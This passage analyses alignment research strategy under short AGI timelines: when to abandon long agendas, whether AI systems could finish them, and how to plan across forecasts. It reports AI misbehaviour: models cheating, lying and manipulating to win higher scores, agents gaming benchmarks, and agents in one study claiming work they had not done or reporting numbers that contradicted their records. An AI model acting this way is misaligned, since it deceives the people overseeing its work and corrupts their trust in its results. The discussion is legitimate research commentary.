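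That reply is weaker now than in 2022, because some researchers think they can improve alignment bit by bit. Jan Leike, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, argues in Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* (March 2026) that developers can update their safeguards along with their models. Adrià Garriga-Alonso quit his AI safety job in December 2025 because he saw "no point" in more speculative alignment work. He thinks developers can fail at alignment many times, learn from the failures and still be fine. Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's founder, still fears there won't be enough time for this before AGI.

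Improving safeguards model by model must also be done in sequence, because developers have to train and test one model before they can apply the lessons to the next. But each round produces something people can use. A group that stops after four of six rounds has better safeguards than it started with, whereas a group that stops two thirds of the way through developing a theory may have nothing. The agendas most at risk from a pivot are therefore long ones that produce nothing useful until the end. A short deadline is less of a threat if researchers can arrange a long agenda to produce useful results along the way.

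This gradual approach is far from certain to work. In *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, Paul Christiano (2026), who helped invent one of the main methods for training chatbots, argues that today's training produces models that increasingly cheat, lie and even manipulate people to get high scores. When developers penalise the cheating, models sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly. He doesn't think we can yet count on any of the proposed fixes.

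Christiano expects AI progress to become much faster within a year or two, but he has not given up on theory. His main job is leading the Alignment Research Center, which is working on a theoretical backup plan in case today's methods fail completely. He also says developers should probably slow down now, which would give the theory more time.

AI may make serial research even more of a bottleneck. Africa (2026), in *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?*, argues that AI is quickly automating the technical execution of alignment research but cannot yet replace human judgment about which directions matter or whether a precise question captures the original worry. Africa thinks this is unlikely to change within 18 months. If so, parallel work is getting faster while conceptual work takes about as long as before, although AI might eventually shorten that too. The forecast may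 be too confident, since Christiano thinks AI has already automated mathematics, the source of several of Soares's examples.

### Work that has to wait for better systems

Starting a sequence of research early helps only if the materials it needs already exist. One commenter on Soares's post gave an example from interpretability. Researchers can't make sense of the visual features a small network learns in order to recognise handwritten digits, but they mostly can when a much deeper network has been trained on a large and varied collection of photographs. Someone who had started with the small network would have spent years on a harder and less informative problem.

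Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, makes a similar point about alignment in general in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He thinks that slowing AI down in 2023 would have made little sense, because models then could not act coherently as agents or deceive much. He compares studying their alignment to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He describes current models, in contrast, as an almost endless source of insight.

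Such a wait changes how much a restart delays the agenda. Suppose the last 12 months of the 36-month agenda require a model that won't exist until month 30. The agenda then can't finish before month 42. Its earlier stages take 24 months, so the group has six months to spare before the model arrives, and a restart in the first six months wouldn't delay completion.

But the comparison with bacteria probably goes too far. The AI safety researcher David Manheim pointed out in 2023 that many machine learning researchers were studying safety problems that theorists had identified years earlier. The theorists could not test their ideas on capable systems, but they could tell later researchers what to look for. Researchers may therefore benefit from asking whether each stage of an agenda needs a better model. The researcher in the earlier example needs the largest models only for her last stage,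 testing the theory.

### When the sequence no longer fits

The need to work in sequence becomes a reason to leave an agenda when the sequence will take longer than the time left. If transformative AI arrives in month 30, a 36-month agenda started today will fail even if no one restarts it, and its researchers would have done better to build monitors. Similarly, in Soares's model, the four people working on 25-year chunks can't finish if AGI is 24 years away, and anyone who took the numbers literally would move them to something else. Yudkowsky, once the leading advocate of mathematical research on goal-directed agents, came to think that timelines were too short for it to have much impact, and MIRI has since changed its strategy.

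Manheim called that conclusion premature. He thought that people who expected alignment research to have only a few years were assuming that policy would fail to gain more time. Such a failure would make every approach less likely to succeed, including the quick ones, while more time would make foundational research more likely to succeed.

He also thought the usual deadline might be the wrong one for this research. Even if policy and ordinary technical methods kept roughly human-level AI in check, he expected them to fail against AI far more capable than people. He hoped these temporary measures might last a decade or even two, which would give theorists time to finish. Ten more years would move the deadline in the restart example from month 48 to month 168, enough time to complete the 36-month agenda several times.

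That is optimistic, since Scott Alexander's median for a broadly similar gap was only four years. Four years would be enough for a 36-month agenda. But if AGI is four years away, even Manheim's two decades would leave a 25-year sequence one year short. His argument is a much stronger reason to stay with agendas that would finish a few years after AGI than with those that would take a generation.

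Manheim also gave a reason for theorists to stay that did not depend on timelines. He argued that language-model safety was no longer so short of money that theory had to compete with it for funding, and that the people who could contribute to mathematical alignment were not all equally suited to machine learning. A mathematician who would make a mediocre engineer gives up less by staying than the value of a good monitoring team would suggest. Manheim accepted that investing in theory was unlikely to lead directly to safety within a few years, and he thought it would be foolish to neglect work critical to the coming decade.

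*If no near-term alignment strategy, research should aim for the long-term* makes a more drastic argument against abandoning long agendas. If a researcher is convinced that AI will probably cause a catastrophe soon and that nothing she could do in the near term would make this less likely, she should choose a long project. She probably won't finish it, but a small chance of being useful is better than none. Recruiting researchers and building up the field would still be worthwhile for the same reason.

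This argument is valid, but its premise has to be almost exactly true. Suppose a long agenda has a 5% chance of finishing in time and a near-term project has a 60% chance. The long agenda is the better choice only if the near-term project, once finished, would be worth less than a twelfth as much. One commenter doubted that anybody could be so sure quick approaches would fail, since people had hardly tried any. The post's author doesn't believe the premise either, and would fund a variety of projects.

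### What an extra year or two would buy

A sequence of research that would run slightly past the deadline can still finish in time if the deadline moves back. In his September essay, Amodei called on AI companies to improve their models more slowly so that safety work could keep up. He thinks "even an extra year or two" before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk, provided researchers used the time to advance alignment.

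In the restart example, one extra year moves the deadline from month 48 to month 60. A group that keeps none of its progress could then restart as late as month 24 instead of month 12, and a group that keeps half could restart at any time before it finished. With two extra years, a group that keeps nothing could restart as late as month 36. Researchers could instead use the extra time for longer agendas. A five-year sequence started now would just fit with one extra year, and a six-year sequence with two.

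The time gained helps only agendas that would otherwise miss the deadline by that amount or less. A 36-month agenda that nobody restarts would have finished anyway, and a 25-year sequence would not finish in either four years or six.

Much of the time would also go to work that is not especially serial. According to NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?*, Amodei wants to use it for better operations, alignment research, interpretability, and testing. Operations include monitoring, data management, and sandboxing (keeping AI systems isolated while they run). A company can speed up much of this work by assigning more people to it. La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo* reports that Anthropic has moved more than 100 employees from its main capabilities teams to alignment and security. In one year, they could supply about 100 person-years,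 as much labour as all the serial research in Soares's model, but they couldn't do 25 years of sequential work in that time.

Anthropic's own measures so far would gain much less than a year. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable, but proposes a legal speed limit. After developing a significantly more capable model, a company would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to improve future ones. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment and has postponed the initial training of its next frontier model by at least six weeks, from November to January.

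Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates how much these measures would delay AI:

- The 60–90-day waiting period would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months.
- The 14-day version, if Anthropic kept to it throughout the period of rapid progress, would delay these milestones by about two and four weeks.
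- The six-week postponement would delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, since the company's other research continues, though Lifland thinks this is a slight underestimate.

These are medians from a model with very uncertain results. If white-collar automation is the deadline, the last date for a restart with no carry-over is month 12. The 14-day period moves that date to about month 13. The longer period moves it to about month 16 or 17, which is useful but still well short of Amodei's extra year. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers the 14-day offer hopelessly inadequate. He assumes that Anthropic might need six more generations of models to reach the capabilities that worry him most, so delaying each by a full 14 days would add only 84 days in total.

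Lifland believes that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, rather than one or two, even allowing for AI companies' plans to speed up safety research with AI. Since America's lead over China is much shorter than that, he thinks such a long slowdown would probably require an international agreement. If he is right, pursuing long agendas is mainly a bet that governments will reach one, since many of these agendas would not mature in time without it.

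The value of extra time also depends on when it comes. Larsen, Wasil and Jimenez argued in November 2022 that a year gained just before AGI would be worth more than a year gained earlier, because the field would be larger and understand the problem better, and researchers would know what kind of system they had to align. They might also have AI assistants that made a year of research five to ten times as valuable. A serial agenda can take full advantage of such a year only if someone has already completed the earlier stages, since a group that starts in the final year would still have to begin with the first stage.

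Larsen and colleagues recommended that 40–60% of alignment researchers work on buying time, compared with the roughly 20% who they thought were doing so. Buying time included persuading AI companies to take the risks more seriously and developing tests that might lead them to delay a dangerous model. They reasoned that the best researchers might be more than 50 to 100 times as valuable as the median one, and that a delay gives all of them more time. They wanted people with promising agendas on the core of the alignment problem to continue that work. By this reasoning, a researcher whose agenda is making no progress might do more for long-term research by leaving it and trying to buy time for someone else's.

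## The case for starting long agendas that AI systems would finish

Soares's model and the restart example both assume that people do all the research. If AI systems could take over a partly finished agenda, a 25-year project might be worth starting even with only four years left.

Vladimir Nesov (2025) argued in *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research*, a three-paragraph post on the forum LessWrong, that partial progress has value even on research that people could not make practical for decades. Once AI systems begin to help with alignment research or do some of it alone, someone must choose what they work on. People can direct them only towards lines of research that they can describe, and the better people understand a line, the further they can direct an AI along it. People could therefore prompt a future AI with an unfinished agenda. Without one, they would have to rely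 more on the AI's own judgment about what matters.

This argument applies even if there is no chance that AI will arrive late. Nesov mainly had in mind decision theory and agent foundations (the mathematics of goal-directed agents). He thought that interpretability and AI control were more likely to be useful in the short term, so they depend less on AI systems to finish them.

### How much of the value survives

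In the handover formula, h is the share of an agenda's value that survives if people don't finish it in time. People almost certainly won't finish an agenda that would take them several decades, so its value is about h × V.

In a reply to Nesov, the commenter Charbel-Raphaël guessed that short timelines make such research less useful by about a factor of ten. If h is 0.1 and the monitoring project keeps 60% of its value, as it does under the shorter timeline in the earlier example, the finished theory has to be worth more than six times as much as the finished monitors. It could be worth that much if it turned out to be the only way to align systems far beyond human ability, but that is a lot to expect of a theory that nobody has been able to test.

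Charbel-Raphaël also suspected motivated reasoning, since people who have spent years on theory would welcome a reason to continue. That is a fair warning, but it doesn't show that the argument is wrong.

Nobody has measured h. It is the product of the chance that someone runs the agenda on capable AI, the chance that the AI makes real progress and people can tell, and the share of that progress that would not have happened without the human start. If these were 50%, 40% and 50%, h would be 0.1.

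Starting a long agenda for AI systems to finish is most valuable when those systems can carry out research but are still poor at choosing what to research. Weaker systems could not finish the agenda. If a much stronger system would have thought of the same agenda in an afternoon, the years that people spent on it added nothing.

### What AI researchers can do so far

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes crisp research tasks from fuzzy ones. Experts reliably agree on whether the answer to a crisp task, such as a mathematical proof, is right, but they may disagree about a fuzzy one, such as deciding what a paper implies. Fuzzy tasks are especially dangerous to delegate when human judgment about them is systematically flawed, and the paper's example is steering a body of research. The agendas Nesov wants to protect contain a lot of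 fuzzy work.

The best results from automated alignment research are on crisp tasks. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, gave agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 ten known faults of small language models, including deception and sycophancy. Five agents worked on each fault in parallel for up to 48 hours. They proposed training methods, trained the model for about 30 minutes at a time, and received scores on public benchmarks. For all ten faults, the top method also improved the model on a benchmark the agents had never seen.

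The team had collected ideas for seven of the faults from 28 experienced safety researchers, and the agents overtook the best human idea after an average of 6.4 hours. The comparison favours the agents, because the people had up to eight hours to develop an idea and could not revise it after seeing results, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 scored methods. Chen and colleagues chose these faults because benchmarks for them already existed, and they warn that the results may not extend to open-ended research that is hard to supervise. Their study is good evidence that AI can finish an alignment project once someone has worked out how to measure success.

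OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) is also mostly about well-specified work. In September, the company announced that, by its own measurements, it had built an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that carries out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the research priorities and judge which results to pursue. More than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. High-level planning made up very little of what the agents wrote, though this could partly reflect what researchers chose to delegate. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher, still under human supervision, by March 2028.

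In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested more open-ended work. They gave an agent based on Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers, one on the personas of language models and the other on detecting when the data a model receives has changed. The agent had six days, $3,000 of API credit and additional computing power for each question. The researchers who wrote the papers then graded its work as if reviewing for a conference, and gave it 2 out of 6 and 1 out of 6.

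The agents did all the engineering, and their first hypotheses resembled the researchers' own, but they failed when those hypotheses ran into problems. On the data question, the agent dismissed six approaches within 14 hours and never tried a fundamentally new one, although it had more than 100 hours left. Instead, it wrote a paper arguing that no such detector could exist. Kirgis and colleagues tested GPT-5.6 Sol on the same question and saw most of the same failures.

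Two papers are a very small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written the work. Some of the core team also disclosed that they were known for doubting that runaway AI progress is imminent. The questions were open-ended but came from empirical machine learning, not agent foundations. The agents received no partial results, so the study tested whether AI can answer a question from scratch, whereas Nesov's argument requires it to continue work that people have begun.

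A later study comes closer to that. In *Into the Unknown*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked ten scientists, most of them connected to US national laboratories, to propose follow-ups to 15 of their own papers in fields such as plasma physics and quantum computing. Each AI agent received the original paper, its code and data, the scientist's proposed direction, and the conditions a good follow-up had to meet. It had no time limit.

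Nine agents wrote 135 papers, none of which met all the conditions. Of these papers, 114 failed an integrity check, most often because the agent claimed work it had not done or reported numbers that contradicted its own records. GPT-6 Astra passed this check on 11 of its 15 papers, while six of the nine agents never passed it.

A paper failed if it missed a single item, and an AI did the grading, so some of the failed papers may still contain useful work. But the agents were continuing finished studies with working code, and the scientists had told them exactly what to aim for, which few researchers do for their successors when they abandon an agenda.

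Nesov's argument is about future systems, so none of this refutes it. Astra's much better record on integrity is a reason to expect improvement, perhaps quickly. But a researcher who left a half-formed theory to unsupervised AI systems of late 2026 should not expect them to finish it.

### Whether a human start helps

Two experiments with automated alignment researchers gave conflicting results. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (April 2026), Wen, Qiu and colleagues tested teams of nine Claude Opus 4.6 agents that looked for ways to train a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision. They gave each agent in one team its own research direction and let the agents in the other team choose their own. The directed team progressed much faster and ended with a better result.

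The directions were only hints, which Anthropic describes as intentionally ambiguous, such as a suggestion to use interpretability tools or to reweight the data. They seem to have helped mainly by getting the agents to try different approaches, since the undirected agents soon converged on a few. This partly supports Nesov, because a field with many agendas could offer many different starting points. But hints of a sentence or two were enough to produce the benefit, and writing them doesn't require years of work on an agenda.

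Chen and colleagues gave more detailed directions and found no benefit. They started 30 runs from ideas written by experienced researchers and let the agents choose their own direction in another 30. Agents given a human idea had to implement it faithfully and try to improve it, but could abandon it if another approach clearly did better. Both groups reached similar scores. Assigning five agents five different human ideas did not help either.

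Published human research may still have helped the agents, even though a researcher's choice of starting idea did not. Both groups had read the same survey of published work before they began. When the team removed that survey from a run on sycophancy, the agents closed 20.7% of the gap to a perfect score instead of 29.4%. That was a single run, so the result is only suggestive.

Published work can also narrow the search for methods. On sycophancy, 98% of the methods the agents proposed trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, an approach that built on an idea from 2023. Nesov hopes for this kind of influence, but it worries Charbel-Raphaël, who thinks a mistaken agenda could entrench bad ideas in the AI's work. He would give future systems less guidance but of higher quality, perhaps about methods and verification.

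For two other faults, Chen and colleagues saw the agents switch to a different training method once it scored better. A mistaken start probably does little lasting harm when a benchmark exposes it. Agent foundations may have no such benchmark, and the agents that Kirgis and colleagues studied didn't restart even when they kept rejecting the work in their own reviews.

Precise guidance may matter more in open-ended research. *Can Frontier Auto Researchers Reconstruct Human Research Decisions in AI?* (2026) found that agents' ideas were consistently closer to those of human researchers when the agents received more detailed directions. They scored 0.49 on empirical analysis but only 0.18 on research that develops benchmarks and evaluations. These scores measure agreement with people, who can be wrong. Still, the low score on benchmarks and evaluations is concerning because Wen and colleagues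 expect designing evaluations to become the main bottleneck in alignment research.

The case for humans starting early is clearest for work that an AI could not quickly repeat. One commenter, avturchin, gave the example of research on ageing, where scientists must follow people for years to collect data. An AI would have to wait for the same data, however fast it could think. Theoretical alignment research involves little work of this kind, because a sufficiently capable AI could probably redo most of the reading and proofs much faster than people.

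### Who would choose to run it

In his reply to Nesov, Jurkovic argued that AI systems might never be assigned to finish a long agenda, because the leaders of AI companies, or AI systems to which they deferred, would decide what a workforce of AI agents studied. He therefore thought researchers with long agendas should concentrate on credibility and on a widely accepted account of how their work would reduce risk. Without these, he wrote, "all the work will likely have been for nothing". He allowed that AI agents might recognize the value of an unpopular agenda and persuade the company to pursue it.

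Jurkovic also expected a period in which agents would be good at carrying out research but poor at managing it. AI companies would then want human experts to supervise large numbers of agents, and would be more likely to hire people with recognised credentials and good relations with the companies. He advised researchers to postpone projects that need a lot of engineering until AI makes the engineering easy, which fits the strengths Kirgis and colleagues observed. He noted that postponing these projects conflicts with building credibility, since a working system can be an especially good way to earn it.

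John Wentworth, who works on agent foundations, thought company leaders would matter much less, because no company had been able to keep its best models far ahead of the others or private for long. As long as one company sold access to its models, outside researchers could run their own agendas, so he thought they should learn to use AI systems well for research instead of trying to persuade executives.

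Lucas Teixeira replied that the companies hold the computing power. He expected them to use much more of it themselves once AI could automate research, which would leave outsiders unable to compete. Finishing an alignment agenda faster would not help if dangerous AI arrived faster still. Wentworth doubted that all the companies would keep their models for themselves, or that computing power would limit alignment research at all.

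Thane Ruthenis thought AI companies might stop offering their best models to the public once the models became too useful for cyberwarfare, or might sell access only to large, wealthy customers. If progress accelerated, public models could be far weaker than the best ones even if they were only 90 days behind.

Events in 2026 partly support both sides. Wen and colleagues spent about $18,000 on their agents' five-day search, which a small nonprofit could afford. But Kirgis and colleagues could not test Anthropic's strongest model, because Anthropic had deliberately limited the model's abilities in frontier AI research. At OpenAI, the top tenth of AI users in the research organisation each use more than $7,000 worth of AI output a day at public prices. An outside group can pay for a serious attempt at its agenda, but a company can pay for hundreds and may have a better model to run them on.

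### Whether people could trust the result

Several commenters worried that by the time AI can finish a long alignment agenda, it may itself be misaligned. People would then be relying on it to solve the problem that makes it untrustworthy. One of them, Haiku, added that AI was becoming harder to correct as it grew more powerful, and that safety research could not outpace capabilities research even from an equal start. If so, AI might be able to finish the theory only when it was too late to apply it.

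Bowkis and colleagues argue that the plan could fail even if the AI is not secretly working against anyone. Training on human approval removes only the errors that reviewers notice. Agents also make unfamiliar kinds of mistakes, and copies of one model are likely to share them, so ten papers that reach the same conclusion may provide much less evidence than they seem to. Scientists in other fields can often correct such errors later, but developers who wrongly conclude that a powerful AI is safe may not get another chance.

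In the studies so far, people had ways to catch AI agents cheating. Chen and colleagues found cheating in 2.4% of the 1,601 methods they checked, mostly by agents resubmitting the same method in the hope of a lucky score. But reviewers of a new theory of agency would have no benchmark to check it against.

The commenter Mis-Understandings concluded that if AI assistance is coming soon, people should first work out how to verify an approach and gather evidence on whether it can ultimately work. That means doing the fuzzy part of an agenda early. In a mathematical agenda, people might settle on definitions that capture the original worry and leave precise conjectures for an AI to prove. Checking a proof is a crisp task, while choosing the definitions takes the kind of judgment that Africa expects to remain a human task for now.

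A theory might therefore become only slightly more useful to hand over to AI systems during years of vague progress, and then much more useful when someone states the problem exactly. An agenda that has to stop early would be much more useful to them if it stopped after that point.

### What to write down before leaving

A researcher who leaves a long agenda can preserve some of its value by making it possible to resume. The instructions that Lee and colleagues gave their agents are a useful template. They covered the direction, the knowledge needed to pursue it, what had to stay fixed, what the agent could change, what would count as success, and which materials to submit. An AI drafted the instructions and grading criteria from the scientists' answers, but the scientists still made 112 edits, about seven per problem.

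An unfinished agenda also needs a record of doubts and failures, which researchers often leave out of published papers. *An AI Scientist that Doesn't Drift* (2026) describes a robotics research system that carries unresolved hypotheses and failed explanations from one batch of experiments to the next. The system also consults a record of one researcher's taste, because the metric the AI optimises cannot by itself determine which directions deserve more work.

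Before leaving for the monitoring team, the researcher in the earlier example should write down:

- the problem in ordinary language and the risk it bears on, so that a successor can notice if the formal version stops matching it
- which assumptions she has tested and which are guesses, with an experiment that could refute each guess
- every approach that failed, why she thinks it failed, and whether the test was strong enough to rule it out
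- what result would count as success, and what should make a successor give up
- where she is stuck and what she would try next
- the code, data and logs behind each result

An agenda's untested assumptions need particular care when AI systems take it over. *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (2026) gave five agents access to code, hypotheses and procedures from earlier related tasks. On average, they found better solutions sooner within a fixed budget, but only one kept a substantial advantage under stricter comparisons. The paper recommends testing inherited assumptions explicitly and continuing to explore alternatives.

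A rule for when to abandon an agenda is useful because AI researchers can give up too early as well as too late. *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?* (2026) describes a system in which a supervising agent has instructions to keep the other agents on their approved directions for a minimum period and prevent "premature pivots".

She could also test the record before she leaves. Bowkis and colleagues propose giving agents the notes, code and other documents from completed projects and comparing how well agents and people continue the work. They also suggest condensing a body of research into a few new pieces and scoring these by how well a separate agent can predict the original conclusions from them. She could try a small version of this by leaving one result out of her notes and seeing whether a colleague or an AI can predict it from the rest.

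Writing the record takes time, but it doesn't have to save much to be worthwhile. Suppose it takes a month and delays the monitors from month 18 to month 19. Under the shorter timeline, the monitors lose about 1.1 percentage points of their value. Assuming the finished theory and the finished monitors would be equally valuable, the month is worth spending if it raises h by about two percentage points. This holds even if the benefit is counted only in the case where transformative AI arrives within three years, which has a 60% chance.

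A good record also makes leaving easier to justify. The earlier calculation counted the old agenda's handover value only if she stayed. If an AI could continue the agenda equally well from the notes she leaves behind, she would get that value either way. The h terms would cancel, and she should again leave if the monitors would be worth more than 67% of the finished agenda.

Handover is therefore a reason for her to stay only if more of her own work would raise h. If six more months would turn her half-finished theory into precise questions that an AI could test, the delay might be worth it. If she expects the theory to be just as vague in six months, she may as well write up what she has and switch now.

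## The case for planning across many possible dates

People who plan around AI often reduce a timeline to a single year, which can misstate a project's value. In an essay for Forethought, Ord breaks down Kokotajlo's distribution, which has a median of 2030, by US presidential term. AI as good as top human experts has a 28% chance of arriving in the current term, 35% in the next, 13% in the one after that, and 24% later. A project that finishes in January 2029 therefore keeps 72% of its value, and one that finishes in January 2033 keeps 37%. Treating 2030 as a deadline would give the first project full value and the second none.

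Planning around a single year also makes plans less stable than the forecasts behind them. If the forecast's median moves from 2030 to late 2028, a planner with a fixed deadline drops the first project completely, although it still has nearly an even chance of finishing in time. Such moves are common. In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, Wiblin (2026) recalls making a video about why experts' timelines had lengthened, but another big shift began before he released it.

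### Why Ord wants a wide distribution

Ord thinks nearly everyone should have what he calls broad timelines. One reason is that well-informed people from different fields have disagreed for years. When two experts disagree, each should expect the other to have the better picture about half the time, but a narrow forecast gives the other's view almost no probability. His other reason is that the experts' own forecasts are wide. Every leading estimate that the research group Epoch AI collected in 2023 had an 80% interval at least 50 years long.

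Ord's median for transformative AI is 2038, and his 80% interval runs from three to 100 years. Kokotajlo's interval is much narrower but still wide. By July, according to Ord's interview in 80,000 Hours' *Where AGI timelines go wrong*, Kokotajlo gave a 10% chance of arrival within nine months, 50% within four years and 90% within 14 years.

Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Ord, was wary of relying on those long tails because forecasters who have modelled fast progress in detail may have added the later years without much thought. The tails might also include scenarios such as a war that destroys civilisation, which have little to do with how hard AI is to build. Ord replied that most plans depend on when the systems will exist, not when companies could have built them. If governments stop companies from building transformative AI before 2035, alignment researchers get the extra years. That seems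 right for someone choosing a project, so a forecast conditional on no slowdown, like some of the AI Futures Project's, gives her too early a deadline.

Disagreement among experts is a weaker reason for a wide distribution when new evidence favours some of them, and Ord gave these figures before METR reported on the speed-up at Anthropic. A wide distribution can also put much of its probability on early dates. If Lifland and colleagues are right that top-expert-dominating AI has a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028, a project that finishes in January 2028 keeps only 35–65% of its expected value, even if their distribution has a long tail.

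### How much better a slow project has to be

Ord's five-year book keeps 80% of its value under his own timeline. Kokotajlo's median was four years away, so a four-year project keeps about half its value under his distribution. Ryan Greenblatt gives full automation of AI research a 25% chance of arriving within two and a half years and a 50% chance within five. If that is the deadline, a five-year project also keeps half its value.

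Quick projects lose some value too, so the comparison that matters is between the two discounts.

| Forecaster | Quicker project | Slower project | Slower project must be worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ord | 3 years, keeps 90% | 5 years, keeps 80% | 1.1 times as much |
| Greenblatt | 2.5 years, keeps 75% | 5 years, keeps 50% | 1.5 times as much |
| Kokotajlo, early 2026 | 1 year, keeps 90% | 4 years, keeps 50% | 1.8 times as much |

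These thresholds are low if slow projects can be ten times as valuable as quick ones, which Ord says is not uncommon. He helped found Giving What We Can, which 17 years later has more than 10,000 members who pledge part of their income to charity. Ten years ago he had to ask what "AI governance" meant, and governments now compete for people who work on it.

But Ord chose these examples knowing that they had worked. A fair comparison would include the organisations that closed and the fields that never formed. His examples also involve growth, where each recruit can bring in others. A technical research agenda doesn't obviously compound in that way. A researcher who wants to use his argument needs her own reason to think that her slow agenda is several times as valuable as the quick alternative.

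Ord guesses that if someone's best option before considering timelines would take five to ten years to pay off, it remains the best about half the time after considering them. On his distribution, the chance of finishing too late would not reverse many choices by itself, because a five-year project has to be worth only 1.25 times as much as one that pays off immediately, and a ten-year project slightly less than twice as much. But the field is also more neglected now than it will be later, which makes immediate work more valuable. If that doubled the value of work with immediate effects, the slow project would have to be worth 2.5 to 4 times as much.

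He also thinks people give too much weight to regret. He would feel awful if transformative AI arrived while a publisher was typesetting his book, but that wouldn't show that he had been wrong to write it. A researcher who drops a good five-year agenda to avoid feeling foolish is likewise giving regret too much weight.

### Greenblatt's reply

In the most popular reply to Ord's essay, Greenblatt accepted much of the argument but thought most people should focus on short timelines. He thinks they offer more leverage, partly because fewer people are working on the problem now. He also argues that short timelines are riskier, that researchers can aim at them more accurately because less will have changed, and that it is easier to think concretely about a world that resembles the present one. He expects work aimed at short timelines to remain useful if AI takes longer, so researchers who wrongly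 assume short timelines would lose little.

Ord told 80,000 Hours that he agreed with nearly all of this but that it didn't apply to everyone. Someone who could work her way into a senior government post by 2035 should probably carry on. The same goes for Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who is looking for a fundamentally different approach to alignment with stronger guarantees. If his first approach fails, his team could switch to a second, given enough time. If governments later consider delaying superintelligence, a credible safe alternative might persuade them that a delay wouldn't mean giving up the benefits of superintelligence for good.

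Ord conceded that people working on AI safety may be more likely to go off in an unproductive theoretical direction when they plan for longer timelines, and that the case for continuing is weaker for them than for the would-be official. This is a substantial concession because many of the agendas that a short deadline threatens most are theoretical. His defence of slow work is strongest for careers and institutions. Among research agendas, it supports those with a definite plan, like Bengio's, more than open-ended theory.

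### Leverage in 2027, 2035 and 2045

Forethought's January 2026 research note *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* disputes part of Greenblatt's position. It compares leverage across three dates for the full automation of AI research, leaving aside how likely each date is.

| Date | Likely leader | Progress after automation | AI safety field |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | One of today's leading US companies | Probably very fast, driven by software | Rich, but unable to spend most of its money in time |
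| 2035 | Probably the US, with a substantial chance of China | Probably slower | Larger, with more time to start organisations and train people |
| 2045 | The US or China, about equally likely | Probably slower still | Two more decades of learning, but perhaps few good openings |

For work that reduces the risk of AI takeover, the note calculates impact as

reduction in the probability of takeover × value of the future if there is no takeover

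People who argue for short timelines usually consider only the first factor. The second matters because preventing a takeover achieves less if people then ruin the future in some other way. The note gives two estimates of the second factor, one from each author, calculated by multiplying the chances of avoiding four kinds of failure. For 2027, one author gave a 76% chance of avoiding extreme concentration of power, 97% of avoiding other catastrophes such as engineered pandemics, 57% of empowering people with good enough values, and 50% of those people avoiding serious mistakes in how they reflect and bargain. The product is 0.21, and the same author's figures for 2035 give 0.27, about 30% more. The other author's estimates were 0.044 for 2027 and 0.068 for 2035, an increase of just over 50%.

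This is where the note's estimate that the future is worth 30–50% more on medium than on short timelines comes from. Someone who could reduce the risk of takeover by one percentage point in the 2035 scenario would need to reduce it by about 1.3 to 1.5 points in the 2027 scenario to do as much good. The main reason is that a sudden, software-driven jump in AI would make it easier for a few people to seize power. Both authors rated 2045 below 2035, mostly because they expect China to have more influence by then and think extreme concentration of power is likelier if it leads. (One of them printed 0.14 for 2045, but the factors multiply to about 0.157, so the advantage of 2035 over 2045 in that estimate should be 75%, not 93%.)

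The authors' estimates of the future's value differ by a factor of about five in the 2027 scenario, so the similar ratios are only mildly reassuring. They call many of the inputs "illegible guesses" and say the short scenario might have come out ahead if they had done the exercise on another day. They think the main lesson is to include the second factor in the calculation at all.

The relative probability of the scenarios can matter much more than a 30–50% difference. Suppose a researcher thinks the 2035 scenario is three times as likely as the 2027 one. She would prefer work aimed at 2027 only if she expected it to reduce risk in that scenario by roughly four to four and a half times as much as the alternative would in the 2035 scenario. If she thinks the 2027 scenario is three times as likely, the work aimed at 2027 needs to reduce risk by only about half as much as the alternative.

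Forethought gives researchers and funders different advice because skilled people and money are most useful on different timelines. If AI research is automated by 2027, skilled people will be scarce, and experienced researchers who can start immediately will be hard to replace. Forethought thinks these researchers could plausibly reduce risk enough to outweigh the lower value of the future in that scenario. Extra money would help less because new projects could hardly absorb tens of billions of dollars in time. Funders who have until 2035 can support new organisations and train people. If AI progress is slower by then, there may also be a long period when money can buy the labour of human-level AI researchers. Forethought therefore suggests that funders focus on dates closer to 2035.

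A funder who focuses on 2035 should still start some long agendas now rather than save everything for the 2030s, even while advising experienced researchers to work on something quicker. The note warns that some work for long timelines suffers if it is put off, and serial research is a clear case.

### Wentworth's 18-month threshold

In *AGI Timelines Are Mostly Not Strategically Relevant To Alignment* (2022), John Wentworth argued that most differences between timelines shouldn't affect what alignment researchers work on. He estimated that a team would need about 18 months to implement the best current alignment idea, run basic tests and deploy it. He thought six months was more realistic, but added time because people tend to underestimate how long projects take. If AGI is more than 18 months away, he argued, researchers should look for better ideas and deepen their understanding, through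 experiments as well as theory, whether AGI is 10 years away or 100.

For recruitment and training, Wentworth put the threshold at about five years. With less time, the field might favor experienced researchers who can contribute now over brilliant students who need years of study. When a commenter asked what would change if deploying an alignment idea also took five years, he said he would then care about the chance of AGI within roughly that time. In his view, then, a timeline matters to research only when there is a real chance that AGI will arrive before people can put their current best idea into practice.

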